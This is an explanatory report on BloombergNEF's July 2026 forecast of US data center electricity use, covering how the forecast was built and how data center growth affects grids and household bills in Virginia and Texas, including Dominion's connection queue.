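# What BloombergNEF's July 2026 data center forecast means for the power grids of Virginia and Texas

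## How electricity is supplied and paid for in Virginia and Texas

Data centers are large buildings full of computers that store and process data for websites, streaming, business software and artificial intelligence. They run day and night, and their computers and cooling equipment use a lot of electricity. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that data centers will use about 20% of US electricity by 2035, up from 5.9%, with higher shares in states such as Virginia and Texas. Virginia already has the largest cluster of data centers in the world, and many developers have recently turned to Texas. The two states organize their electricity supply very differently, so a data center can affect household bills in different ways in each.

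### Power, energy and load factor

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A machine that draws one megawatt (MW, a million watts) for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, a town of 10,000 people needs about 10 MW, while the largest new data centers can each draw from 100 to over 200 MW. The study also describes planned campuses that would draw well over 1,000 MW, more than the state's largest nuclear reactor can produce.

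Grid planners worry most about peak load, the highest demand at any one time, because they need enough plants and lines to meet it, even if these stand partly idle for the rest of the year. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. It met a record peak of 91.1 GW at 6 p.m. on July 22, 2026, during a heat wave (Mey, 2026, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW*).

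Load factor is average demand divided by the highest demand. Most customers have a fairly low one, since they use much more on a hot afternoon than on a mild night. Data centers hardly vary. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electric utility, has a load factor of about 90% among its data center customers, according to Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, a presentation by the director of the company's data center practice. For a data center with a peak of 1 GW, the yearly energy is then:

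1 GW × 0.90 × 8,760 hours = 7,884 gigawatt-hours, or about 7.9 TWh

Roughly 657,000 households would use that much at 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month each, which Virginia's regulator treats as typical. Demand on the Texas grid as a whole is much less steady. ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026) gives 488 TWh of use in 2025 and a summer peak of 83.7 GW, a load factor of about 67%. Texas therefore uses about 5.8 TWh a year for each gigawatt of peak load, while a gigawatt of data centers uses about a third more. Data centers can thus take a larger share of a state's annual electricity use than of its peak load, so it matters which share a forecast refers to.

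This calculation is accurate only if it uses the demand that a data center actually reaches. Developers often request more than that, and Blackwell warns of a "big difference" between the two figures. A site that requests 1 GW but never draws more than 600 MW would use about 4.7 TWh a year, not 7.9 TWh.

### Virginia

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it in bulk over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines bring it to homes and businesses. In much of Virginia, a single company, Dominion, runs power plants, owns both kinds of lines and bills customers. It has 2.8 million customers and more than 20,000 MW of power plants.

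Outside Dominion's territory, a subsidiary of American Electric Power serves part of Virginia, and 13 customer-owned cooperatives serve much of the rest. JLARC expected about 60% of the growth in data centers to occur in the cooperatives' territories. Most of them plan to buy power for those data centers on the wholesale market rather than build plants. A data center can therefore buy its power from a cooperative and still depend on Dominion's transmission lines.

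The State Corporation Commission (SCC) approves new plants and transmission lines in Virginia and sets the rates that utilities charge. Utilities must serve every customer in their territory, though not immediately, and the SCC must give them a chance to recover reasonable costs and earn a fair profit. Dominion, for example, asked for another $822 million in yearly revenue for 2026 and a further $345 million for 2027. The SCC's *Final Order* (2025) allowed $565.7 million and $209.9 million. This added $11.24 a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027 to a typical household's bill, which was $149.92 a month in July 2025.

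These rates are based on forecasts of what the utility will spend, so expected data center growth can affect bills before the data centers open. The SCC accepted only part of Dominion's forecast. It counted the spending and revenue tied to signed service agreements and to signed or pending construction authorizations. Dominion can seek to recover any spending beyond that later.

The utilities are part of a larger grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Dominion joined in 2005, according to a PJM regulatory filing (2026). PJM directs the flow of power, plans transmission and runs the wholesale markets in which utilities and power plants trade. It owns no plants and cannot order anyone to build one, but it requires utilities to secure enough plant capacity for the next three years of expected demand, plus a reserve. It also holds a capacity auction, in which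 plant owners win payments for being available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling energy. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM, so Virginia cannot change these rules by itself.

Virginia relies heavily on this larger grid. JLARC put the state's net imports at 38 TWh a year, although some of that electricity comes from plants that Virginia utilities own in other states.

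JLARC traces Northern Virginia's data center cluster to data-processing contractors who wanted to be near federal agencies in the mid-20th century. An internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, drew telecommunications and internet companies in the 1990s. Fiber lines, available land and cheap, reliable power brought more. The cluster itself then attracted more data centers, since those close together can exchange data faster. In 2010 the state added a sales tax exemption on computers and other equipment, which saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023. By JLARC's count, Northern Virginia had 13% of the world's reported data center capacity, with about half of the state's industry in Loudoun County.

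### Texas

Most Texans get their electricity through several companies rather than a single utility like Dominion. The state legislature restructured the electricity market in 1999. In most of the ERCOT area, competing firms now own the power plants, regulated companies own the wires, and a separate group of competing firms, called retail electric providers, sells to households. About 75% of the region's electricity demand comes from areas where customers can choose their retailer, according to ERCOT's *Fact Sheet* (2025). City-owned utilities and cooperatives serve most of the rest.

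ERCOT is a nonprofit that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Like PJM, it directs the flow of power and runs a wholesale market but owns no plants or lines. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) oversees ERCOT, licenses retailers and sets what the wires companies may charge. In the competitive areas, the PUC does not set the price of power, which is the biggest difference from the SCC's role in Virginia. Retailers offer fixed, variable and prepaid plans (ERCOT, *Grid Insights Retail Market*, 2025), and customers can switch if they dislike the price.

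Ascend Analytics' *Can ERCOT's Energy Supply Keep Pace with Soaring Demand Appetite?* notes that ERCOT, unlike most US power markets, has neither a capacity market nor a mandate to procure new plants. An investor who builds a plant in Texas has to recover the cost mainly by selling energy, including at high prices when supply runs short.

Texas also has to rely largely on its own power plants. Biomass plants and links to other grids together made up only 0.8% of ERCOT's expected capacity for summer 2025. Virginia, by contrast, can buy power from plants across 13 states when its own fall short. ERCOT's isolation keeps its wholesale and transmission rates outside FERC's control, so the PUC and the legislature can change the rules faster than Virginia can change PJM's.

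Demand in ERCOT grew by about 5.7% in 2025, the fastest of any US grid. ERCOT attributes this to Texas's business-friendly policies, quick connections for customers and open access to transmission. ERCOT is praising its own rules, but other facts support its explanation. Developers added about 62,000 MW of plants and batteries from 2021 to 2025, half of it solar, and wholesale prices were low in 2024 and 2025 after adjusting for inflation. AI has also made data centers less dependent on places like Northern Virginia, because training a model does not require a fast connection to nearby users. Building in Northern Virginia has also become harder. Land is scarce, and in July 2024 Dominion told customers that new large connections would take one to three years longer than before.

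### How a data center reaches a household bill

JLARC commissioned an independent study, which found that Virginia's data centers pay for the costs they cause. JLARC also concluded that the growth of data centers will probably raise everyone else's bills. Both findings can be true because of how utilities share costs among customers.

A hypothetical utility serves ten units of demand at $10 each, for a total of $100. A data center then needs five more units, which cost $16 each because they require expensive new plants and lines. The total rises to $180 for 15 units, or $12 per unit. The data center pays $60, in proportion to its use, but the older customers now pay $120 for what used to cost them $100. If the utility had spare capacity and the extra units cost only $5 each, the average would fall to $8.33 per unit and everyone would benefit. For decades Virginia was closer to this second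 case, because new customers arrived gradually and the existing system had room for them.

JLARC estimated how much the first case could add to the bill of a Dominion household that paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. By 2040, data center growth would add $14 a month if half of the expected demand materialized, $33 if all of it did, and $37 if all of it did and utilities also met the state's clean energy law, all in 2024 dollars. The two higher figures assume a pace of construction that JLARC thought very difficult to achieve. All three estimates leave out the cost of local distribution and of many of the transmission lines needed inside Dominion's area.

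Higher demand affects bills most directly through the price of energy. When demand rises, more expensive plants have to run, which raises the wholesale price for every buyer. Virginia's average hourly prices in 2025 were above the PJM average, according to PJM's *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026). Dominion's households pay for fuel and purchased power through a separate part of the bill, the fuel factor, which changes every year. These changes can be large. FXBG Advance's *Another Data-Center-Driven Rate Increase from Dominion* reported that one year's shortfall would have added $22 to the average monthly bill. Fuel prices also affect that figure, so it does not measure what data centers add to bills.

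Texas retailers buy electricity at the wholesale price and build it into their plans, so a household on a fixed rate pays for an increase only after its contract ends. So far there is little sign that data centers have raised the wholesale price. McDonald (2026), who heads the independent monitor of the ERCOT market, found in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that the overall wholesale cost rose by 13.8% in 2025 while the price of natural gas rose by 61%. The surcharge that applies when reserves are low averaged two cents per MWh, the lowest since ERCOT introduced it. McDonald attributes these outcomes to a surplus of supply. The surplus may not last, since ERCOT expects reserves to approach the recommended minimum as demand grows.

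Virginia households, unlike those in Texas, pay through a capacity auction for power plants to be available. If PJM expects more demand, it has to secure more plants. That can raise the auction price for everyone on the grid, so a data center in Ohio can raise a bill in Richmond. Prices rose this way in the auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28, which both hit their price caps. Dominion asked to move the cost of the capacity it buys from base rates, which the SCC reviews every two years, to the fuel factor. The SCC kept the cost in base rates; moving it would have changed when households paid, but not how much.

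The closest equivalent in Texas is the reserves that ERCOT pays plants and batteries to hold ready for the next few hours. ERCOT has bought far more of these since a winter storm caused widespread blackouts in 2021. It argues that it needs them because solar and wind output varies and batteries run down. McDonald thinks ERCOT now buys well beyond what reliability requires. In McDonald's view, the excess holds down energy prices, which weakens the incentive to build plants for later. If McDonald is right, Texans are paying for extra safety today that will somewhat reduce their power supply in the 2030s.

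New transmission lines usually serve many customers, so their cost is hard to attribute to a data center. PJM's 2025 plan includes $7.16 billion of transmission projects in Virginia. Virginians will not necessarily pay all of that, because PJM divides costs among utilities under rules that FERC approves. The SCC then oversees the split among customers. When JLARC examined these costs, Dominion assigned 55% of its transmission-related costs to households and 16% to the rate class that held most data centers. Texas is planning more than 2,400 miles of lines at 765 kilovolts, a higher voltage than its grid has used before. The PUC decides how to divide the cost.

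Virginia protects households from the cost of local wires better than from other electricity costs. A data center is usually too big for the ordinary distribution system, so it connects to a transmission line through its own substation. Dominion requires minimum payments that cover the substation's cost, and the cooperatives make the data center pay for it directly. Households can still end up paying for some upgrades. If Dominion raises the voltage of a line to serve data centers, every other substation on that line may need new equipment, including substations that households pay for. Texas households pay for their local wires through delivery charges that retailers include in their prices. The PUC sets these charges and lists them on a web page that it updates monthly, according to San Saba News' *Transmission and Distribution Rates Now Available for Consumers on PUCT Website*.

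## BloombergNEF's forecast and its figures for the two regions

BloombergNEF published its forecast on July 21, 2026. Only clients can read the full report, but the firm's public summary, *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), gives the main national figures. BloombergNEF expects US data center capacity to reach 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, respectively 52% and 83% more than it forecast in December 2025. It expects training and running AI models to take up more than half of the total.

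BloombergNEF expects data centers' share of US electricity to rise from 5.9% now to about 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026). For comparison, all US factories combined used 25.7% last year, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*.

The gigawatt figures measure capacity, the most power that data centers could draw at once, while the percentages measure energy used over a year. Several press reports call the 194 GW "demand", which makes it easy to confuse capacity with energy use.

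### How BloombergNEF made the forecast

BloombergNEF starts its forecast with a list of individual data center projects. According to Utility Dive, a map in the December 2025 forecast divided the projects into those under construction, those committed and those at an early stage. To estimate how soon projects can open, the firm also tracks how long they take to develop, from the first preparations to the end of construction.

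In July, BloombergNEF split its forecast by type of developer for the first time. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services), take 5.3 years to develop a data center, while all other developers take 8.4. Nearly all of the difference is in preconstruction, which takes hyperscalers 3 years and the others 5.7. Construction takes 2.3 and 2.7 years, respectively. The slower developers still account for most of the forecast capacity. By 2035 they would have 138 GW, nearly five times as much as now, while hyperscalers would triple their capacity to 57 GW.

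Data centers take so long to develop that a list of current projects is a reasonable basis for a 2035 forecast. At the average pace, a project that a hyperscaler began preconstruction on in July 2026 would be finished in late 2031, and one by another type of developer in late 2034. Most data centers that will be running in 2035 must therefore already be on the list or be added very soon.

The 2030 figure is harder to reconcile with these averages. BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for its increase is the longer project list. Companies have announced another 101 GW since December 2025, which raised the capacity likely to open by 2030. But even a hyperscaler that began preconstruction that December would, on average, finish in spring 2031. The new projects can count toward the 2030 figure only if their developers did much of the preparation before announcing them, or if they build faster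 than average. Development times are getting shorter, but small delays could still make the 2030 figure too high.

BloombergNEF also made a separate scenario based on AI chip sales instead of data center projects. It uses a sales forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence, another Bloomberg research group, to estimate how much power the chips would need if nothing else limited their use. In this scenario, companies would add 325 GW of capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. BloombergNEF's main forecast for US additions over the same period is 63 GW lower, at about 144 GW, because it expects energy constraints to limit construction. The true gap is larger because the chip scenario excludes data centers that do not run AI.

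The firm treats the chip scenario as an upper bound and lists four things that could close the gap. Companies might use new chips to replace old ones, send more of them abroad or buy fewer than expected, any of which would mean that the chip scenario was too high. They might also build data centers and power plants at an unprecedented rate, which would give the US more data centers than the main forecast predicts.

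### From capacity to a share of electricity

If 194 GW of data centers ran at full power all year, they would use:

194 GW × 8,760 hours = 1,699,440 gigawatt-hours, or about 1,700 TWh

The United States used 4,051 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*. Running at full capacity all year, the data centers would use the equivalent of 42% of that. BloombergNEF's 20% figure must therefore assume that they run well below capacity.

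To work out how far below, one needs a figure for total US consumption in 2035. BloombergNEF's summary does not include the one it used. The US Energy Information Administration forecasts slightly more than 4,230 TWh for 2027, which means growth of about 2.2% a year from 2025. If that rate continued, the total would reach about 5,030 TWh in 2035:

0.20 × 5,030 TWh = 1,006 TWh
1,006 TWh ÷ 1,700 TWh = 0.59

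On this estimate, the average data center would draw 59% of its capacity. The result does not depend much on how fast other customers' electricity use grows. It would be 56% if all other customers used no more in 2035 than they do now, and 62% if their use grew by 1% a year.

By a similar calculation, data centers now use about 58% of their capacity. Their 5.9% of the 2025 total is about 239 TWh, or 27 GW on average, and BloombergNEF's growth multiples (a tripling to 57 GW and a near quintupling to 138 GW) imply that the country has about 47 GW of capacity now. The firm's own utilization figure in December 2025 was 59%, according to De Chant (2025), in *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035*.

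The December forecast, however, had utilization rising to 69%. At that rate, 194 GW would use about 1,170 TWh, which would be 20% of the total only if the country used nearly 5,900 TWh, 45% more than in 2025. Either BloombergNEF also expects very strong growth from other customers, or it has lowered its utilization assumption. ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* reports that data centers worldwide could use an additional 1,935 TWh by 2033. If that figure comes from the chip scenario's 325 GW, utilization there is 68%, which would suggest that BloombergNEF still assumes a high rate for AI.

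All of these percentages are far below Dominion's load factor of about 90% because utilization compares average demand with all installed capacity, including spare equipment and halls that are not yet full, while load factor compares it with the peak that customers actually reach. If 194 GW were the peak demand of data centers, and they ran at Dominion's load factor, they would use about 1,530 TWh a year, close to 30% of US electricity. A 20% share implies average demand of about 115 GW and, at the same load factor, a peak of about 128 GW, which is a third less than the headline figure.

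### PJM is not Virginia

Press reports put data centers' share of electricity in 2035 at 34% in PJM and 22% in ERCOT. BloombergNEF's public summary contains neither figure. Axios's same-day coverage of the report described demand as "quite concentrated" in the two regions but gave no regional percentages. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives both figures, crediting the news site TechCrunch, and ITdaily gives the same two. The figures are probably correct, since they fit the national figure and the two outlets agree, but both accounts are second-hand.

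Neither the summary nor the press coverage gives a separate share for Virginia or Texas. This hardly matters for Texas if ERCOT still serves about 90% of the state's demand in 2035. Data centers' share of Texas demand would then be just under 20% if the rest of the state had none, and 22% if their share there were the same as in ERCOT.

PJM's 34% is an average across its whole territory, so it can differ greatly from Virginia's own share. Suppose a grid uses 1,000 units of electricity, 200 of them in one state. If data centers use half of the electricity in that state and 30% elsewhere, they use 100 units in the state and 240 outside it, which is 34% of the grid's total.

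The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, puts data centers at 25% of Virginia's electricity use today and 41% to 59% by 2030 in its 2026 scenarios (E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). Even the low end is above BloombergNEF's 2035 figure for PJM. EPRI expects data centers to pass 20% by 2030 in seven other states: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Texas is not one of them, which is consistent with BloombergNEF's figure of 22% for ERCOT in 2035.

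| Area | Share now | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.9% | about 12% | 20% | BloombergNEF |
| PJM | – | – | 34% | BloombergNEF, through press reports |
| ERCOT | – | – | 22% | BloombergNEF, through press reports |
| Virginia | 25% | 41–59% | – | EPRI |

The range of 41% to 59% is much wider in terms of electricity than the percentages suggest. Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race* (2025) cites an earlier EPRI estimate that data centers in Virginia used nearly 34 TWh in 2023, 26% of the state's total. Everyone else in the state therefore used about 97 TWh. If they still do in 2030, data centers would need about 67 TWh, twice their 2023 use, to reach a share of 41%, and about 139 TWh, four times their 2023 use, to reach 59%. The range is so wide because each new data center also adds to the state's total, so every further percentage point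 takes more electricity than the last.

In its previous forecast, in December 2025, BloombergNEF gave a figure for Texas alone. It expected the state's data center capacity to more than double to 14 GW by 2035, according to Axios' *The data center boom upwardly revised* (2025). It also thought data centers could begin to strain the Texas grid as early as 2028, even with solar power tripling over the decade and storage growing from 10 GW to 40 GW.

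The firm must have raised that 14 GW forecast considerably since. A 22% share of ERCOT's 2025 total would be 107 TWh, and even at 69% utilization, data centers would need about 18 GW of capacity to use that much. They would need still more by 2035, when ERCOT's total will be far higher. For PJM, the December forecast was that data centers could add 31 GW of load in five years. Utility Dive reported that new power plants would supply about 3 GW less than that.

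### Two versions of the grid gap

The country would have to add roughly 15 GW of data centers a year to go from about 47 GW to 194 GW by 2035, which is more than the grid has ever connected in a year. BloombergNEF's work has led to two published estimates of how far short the grid would fall.

The US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year, according to BloombergNEF's summary. If it never exceeds that pace, developers would have to build 48 GW of gas plants at data centers by 2035 for the forecast to come true. They have announced 124 GW of such plants, but only slightly more than half of that capacity has a target date.

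Tom's Hardware gives the record as 7.1 GW. If the grid matched that every year through 2035, the country would still be 19 GW short, even after counting on-site gas.

The 48 GW figure is the amount of on-site gas needed, and the 19 GW figure is the shortfall that would remain once those gas plants were running, so the two do not contradict each other. The two records, 7.1 GW and 10 GW a year, are harder to reconcile, and neither source explains why they differ. The difference matters because the grid would connect 29 GW less over ten years at the lower rate. The public summary is the better source for BloombergNEF's current view because the firm wrote it.

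Both versions assume that the grid keeps up a record pace for about a decade. Equipment delays alone could prevent that, because high-power transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage a large site can use, can take as long as five years to arrive.

### How far to trust the forecast

BloombergNEF has more than doubled its figure for 2035 in 15 months. *Power for AI* (Kou and Limandibhratha) reports that in April 2025 the company expected 78 GW and a share of 8.6%. BloombergNEF then raised the figure twice.

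| Published | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2035 | Share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 78 GW | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW | 106 GW | – |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW | 20% |

Each revision brought the expected growth forward by about five years. BloombergNEF's December forecast for 2030 matched its previous forecast for 2035, and its July forecast for 2030 exceeded the December forecast for 2035.

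BloombergNEF may have been too cautious before and has now caught up. E&E News' *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* noted in December that the firm tended to forecast less growth than the federal government and other analysts. Even the 106 GW forecast was lower than estimates from Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey, according to Axios. The power that the grid actually supplied to US data centers rose by 25% in 2025 and has nearly tripled since 2020, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

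Alternatively, the forecast may follow announcements too closely. Between December and July, companies announced another 101 GW of projects and BloombergNEF raised its figure for 2035 by 88 GW. Shorter development times may explain part of that increase, so the 88 GW does not show that the firm expects 87% of the new projects to succeed. But announcing a project costs far less than building one, and a forecast that rises almost as fast as announcements will be too high if many of the projects are never built.

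One utility's experience offers some evidence of how many projects would remain if developers had to commit money to them. Ohio Power introduced terms that required large customers to make such a commitment when requesting power. Its pipeline of demand then fell by more than half, from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). However, this is a single utility, and its pipeline is not the same as BloombergNEF's list of projects, which may already leave out the weakest requests.

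Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW. Experienced developers are also taking on projects much larger than any they have completed. BloombergNEF compared the size of each of the 100 largest projects with that of the largest one its developer had previously completed, and the median ratio rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025. Lloyd Arnold, who co-wrote the report, told a briefing that inexperience does not necessarily mean more cancellations but does raise the risk that projects go wrong, Inside Climate News reported. In the past, this risk mostly disappeared once construction began, but BloombergNEF thinks it may be rising in West Texas.

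Local opposition has had less effect so far than the headlines suggest. Nathalie Limandibhratha, another author of the forecast, counted 20 data centers canceled this year against a much larger number going ahead. Delays may be a bigger problem. According to Tom's Hardware, close to half of the data centers planned for this year are projected to open late or never be built. A delay of a year or two would lower the 2030 figure much more than the 2035 one.

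Inside Climate News is more skeptical than BloombergNEF and doubts that AI companies will earn enough to pay for all this construction. It cites a report that OpenAI was on course to miss its advertising revenue target by about 90%. This is weak evidence about the whole industry, which has other ways to make money. But the question matters for the forecast, because a list of projects cannot show whether customers will still want the computing in 2033.

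US electricity use rose from 3,813 TWh in 2019 to 4,051 TWh in 2025, or by about 40 TWh a year across all customers. By the estimate above, BloombergNEF's forecast requires data centers alone to add about 77 TWh a year until 2035. Growth in total use has already picked up, to 2.6% in 2024, which is roughly 100 TWh a year at today's level of use. The forecast is possible at that pace, but data centers would have to account for most of the growth.

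### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasters have also been raising their figures, but the figures remain far apart. BloombergNEF found a gap of more than 100 GW between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is more than all US nuclear plants can produce.

In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios. EPRI starts from a lower estimate of data centers' current share of US electricity, 4% to 5% compared with BloombergNEF's 5.9%. In September 2025, the research firm Rhodium Group published a middle estimate in which data centers' electricity demand nearly doubled by 2030. BloombergNEF's forecast is somewhat higher, because it has their share of US electricity doubling over a similar period while total use also grows. By April 2026, Rhodium was modeling faster growth as well. Rhodium's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand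 from Data Centers* (2026) compared projections from 11 sources and found that recent ones tend to be higher than older ones.

That pattern makes it risky to compare forecasts made at different times. In an older forecast, which the Atlantic Council cited in March 2025, the consultancy Grid Strategies projected that total US electricity demand would grow 15.8% by 2029. That figure covers every kind of customer, so it cannot be used to check a forecast for data centers. It is close to the 14% or so that five years of growth at the 2024 rate would produce.

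Estimates of current demand also differ. S&P Global estimated that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to US data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, in 2025, while BloombergNEF's figure was 40 GW. For 2026, S&P forecast 16.6 GW in Virginia and 13.5 GW in Texas. The Texas figure is almost as high as BloombergNEF's December forecast for the state in 2035.

These S&P figures are probably closer to capacity, or to what customers have arranged to draw. They cannot be average use, because data centers drawing a constant 16.6 GW would use 145 TWh a year, more than the roughly 131 TWh that all of Virginia used in 2023. S&P's own publications also differ widely. In a July article, S&P Global (2026) forecasts that data center demand in ERCOT will grow from about 2.2 GW in 2025 to 4 GW in 2026, and possibly to 8 GW by 2030. The part of Texas outside ERCOT is too small to explain the difference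 between 4 GW and 13.5 GW. S&P may have defined data centers differently, or measured use in one case and capacity in the other, which may explain more of the difference.

The most recent outside assessment comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In November 2026 it forecast that data centers' electricity demand worldwide will double by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). BloombergNEF expects demand to quadruple by 2035, to 2,354 TWh, which is roughly the same pace. The IEA also found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that companies will not build all of them (Asianet Newsable, November 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The national total could therefore be about right even if both states get fewer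 data centers than developers have planned, because some projects would move to places where the grid has room.

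## Dominion Energy's data center queue and supply plan in Virginia

Data centers have asked Dominion for about 70 GW of power, nearly three times as much as all the customers on its lines have ever used at once. The data centers it already serves drew about 4 GW when demand peaked in 2025. Dominion has to decide how much of the difference to build for. Power plants and transmission lines take so long to build that it must decide before it knows which projects are serious.

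### Requests and actual demand

Dominion gave the 70 GW figure to the SCC in February 2026. About 25 GW of it has connection dates up to the end of 2031, and the other 45 GW has no dates (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). The system's record peak was then 24.7 GW, set on a cold day in January 2025. At the end of July, Storrow (2026) reported in *Dominion touts data center boom as NextEra merger faces growing scrutiny* that nine of Dominion's ten highest days for power use fell in 2026, so the utility has probably come close to that peak or passed it since. Storrow put the record at 25 GW.

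New requests arrive much faster than Dominion can connect data centers. The company told the SCC that it receives about 10 requests a month, typically for a combined 2 to 3 GW, which would make 24 to 36 GW a year. Dominion's chief executive told S&P Global that the company had connected about 1 GW of data center capacity in each of the past three years, up from 0.1 or 0.2 GW a decade ago. To connect all 25 GW that have connection dates by the end of 2031, it would have to average more than 4 GW a year. Many of those dates will probably slip unless a lot of the projects drop out first.

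Even after Dominion connects a data center, the site's demand grows slowly. Virginia's data centers used 3.583 GW in 2024, according to company testimony that JoJack cites, and they used about 4 GW in 2025. If the two figures cover the same customers, connecting roughly 1 GW of new capacity raised demand by only about 0.4 GW.

Dominion reports a different total to investors. At the end of October 2026, the company had 54.9 GW of data center capacity "in various stages of contracting", according to DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*. That total counts projects whose developers have signed at least one contract with Dominion, while the 70 GW counts requests to connect to Dominion's transmission lines, including those that cooperatives make for their own customers. For example, Rappahannock Electric Cooperative asked for a new substation to supply a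 300 MW data center in Caroline County by August 2029, according to PJM's *Dominion Supplemental* (2025).

News From The States' *New state law mandates review of Dominion’s load forecasting* (2026) put the requests without dates at 75 GW in April, but that figure is probably the total for all requests. The total was 70 GW in February, and two months of new requests at the usual pace would bring it to about 75 GW.

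| Measure | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers' demand at the system peak | 4 GW | 2025 |
| Data center capacity under final service contracts | over 12 GW | October 2026 |
| Record peak load, all customers | about 25 GW | July 2026 |
| Requests with a connection date | 25 GW | February 2026 |
| Data center capacity at any stage of contracting | 54.9 GW | October 2026 |
| All requests | 70 GW | February 2026 |

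### From request to connection

A developer starts by requesting a delivery point, where power leaves Dominion's transmission system. In a cooperative's territory, the cooperative makes the request. Dominion used to manage these requests without a formal queue. It now takes requests above 100 MW in batches of about 10 and caps each project at 300 MW, News From The States reported. A campus of more than 1,000 MW, like those JLARC described, would exceed that cap as one project.

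Dominion's own customers then sign three contracts in turn. Blackwell (2026) described the terms in a letter to PJM.

The first is an engineering letter of authorization, which requires the developer to control a site, submit an engineered site plan and deposit $250,000, or about 83 cents per kilowatt for a 300 MW project. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could arrive. After that, the developer can withdraw.

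After the study, the developer has 90 days to request a construction letter of authorization and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. A developer that signs must repay everything Dominion has invested on its behalf if it later cancels. It must also put down deposits before Dominion orders equipment with long delivery times, and it typically gets them back about three years later, when the site receives power. In return, Dominion reserves capacity for the project.

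The last contract, the electric service agreement, sets the contracted capacity, the collateral and the rate the customer will pay. Dominion will not install a meter without this agreement. A developer that refuses to sign it loses the connection and still owes Dominion for what the utility has built.

| Contract | What the developer pays or risks | Capacity, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter of authorization | $250,000 deposit | 30.1 GW |
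| Construction letter of authorization | All of Dominion's investment in the project, plus equipment deposits | 7.1 GW |
| Electric service agreement | Collateral and the charges under the customer's rate | 9.8 GW |

In July 2025, developers of 64% of the 47 GW under contract could still withdraw by paying only for an engineering study. Some of these projects do go forward, and the capacity under service agreements had grown from 9.8 GW to more than 12 GW by October 2026.

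The data center industry itself thinks the early stages are too easy. In the SCC's case on the queue, Google's lawyer argued that Dominion lacks strong tools to weed out speculative or duplicate requests, which distort forecasts and probably raise costs for everyone. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, complained that Dominion treats well-funded projects the same as speculative ones and that the queue could take up to 15 years to clear. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) put the longest wait at seven years. Large companies have an interest in stricter terms because they can afford deposits that would drive smaller rivals out of the queue, but they are right that a batch limit slows requests without separating serious projects from speculative ones.

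Dominion defends the process as a way to protect the grid and avoid building for customers who never arrive. The SCC asked the utility to consider a faster path for some applications, but Dominion had not offered one by April 2026.

Ohio Power's pipeline fell by more than half under stricter terms, which gives a rough idea of what such terms might do at Dominion. The same proportional drop would take Dominion's requests from 70 GW to about 30 GW, which would still be more than its record peak demand.

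Connecting to the grid may also become more expensive for data centers. In August 2026 the SCC ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to them (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). The commission may later consider doing the same for lines farther from the data centers.

### How Dominion and PJM forecast the load

Dominion does not make its forecast by adding up requests. It has metered its data center customers in detail since 2013 and projects their growth from that record. According to Blackwell, it models its seven largest or fastest-growing customers separately and treats the remaining 45 or so as an eighth group. It runs three statistical models for each of the eight and picks the one that best fits past growth and what it knows of the customer's plans. The sum of the eight is its high scenario. For the low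 scenario, it runs four models on the industry as a whole and picks one. PJM receives the average:

Forecast = (sum of the eight chosen models + the chosen whole-industry model) ÷ 2

Dominion forecasts 16.6 GW of data center demand by 2046. Speculative requests cannot directly inflate this figure, which is an advantage over counting projects. But Dominion's staff choose which models to use, and past demand, which came mostly from cloud computing, may be a poor guide to AI. The forecast is also lower than some of the company's public statements imply. Utility Dive reported that data center demand had grown 20% a year for a decade and that Dominion projected similar growth well into the future. The forecast implies growth of only about 7% a year, from 4 GW in 2025 to 16.6 GW in 2046.

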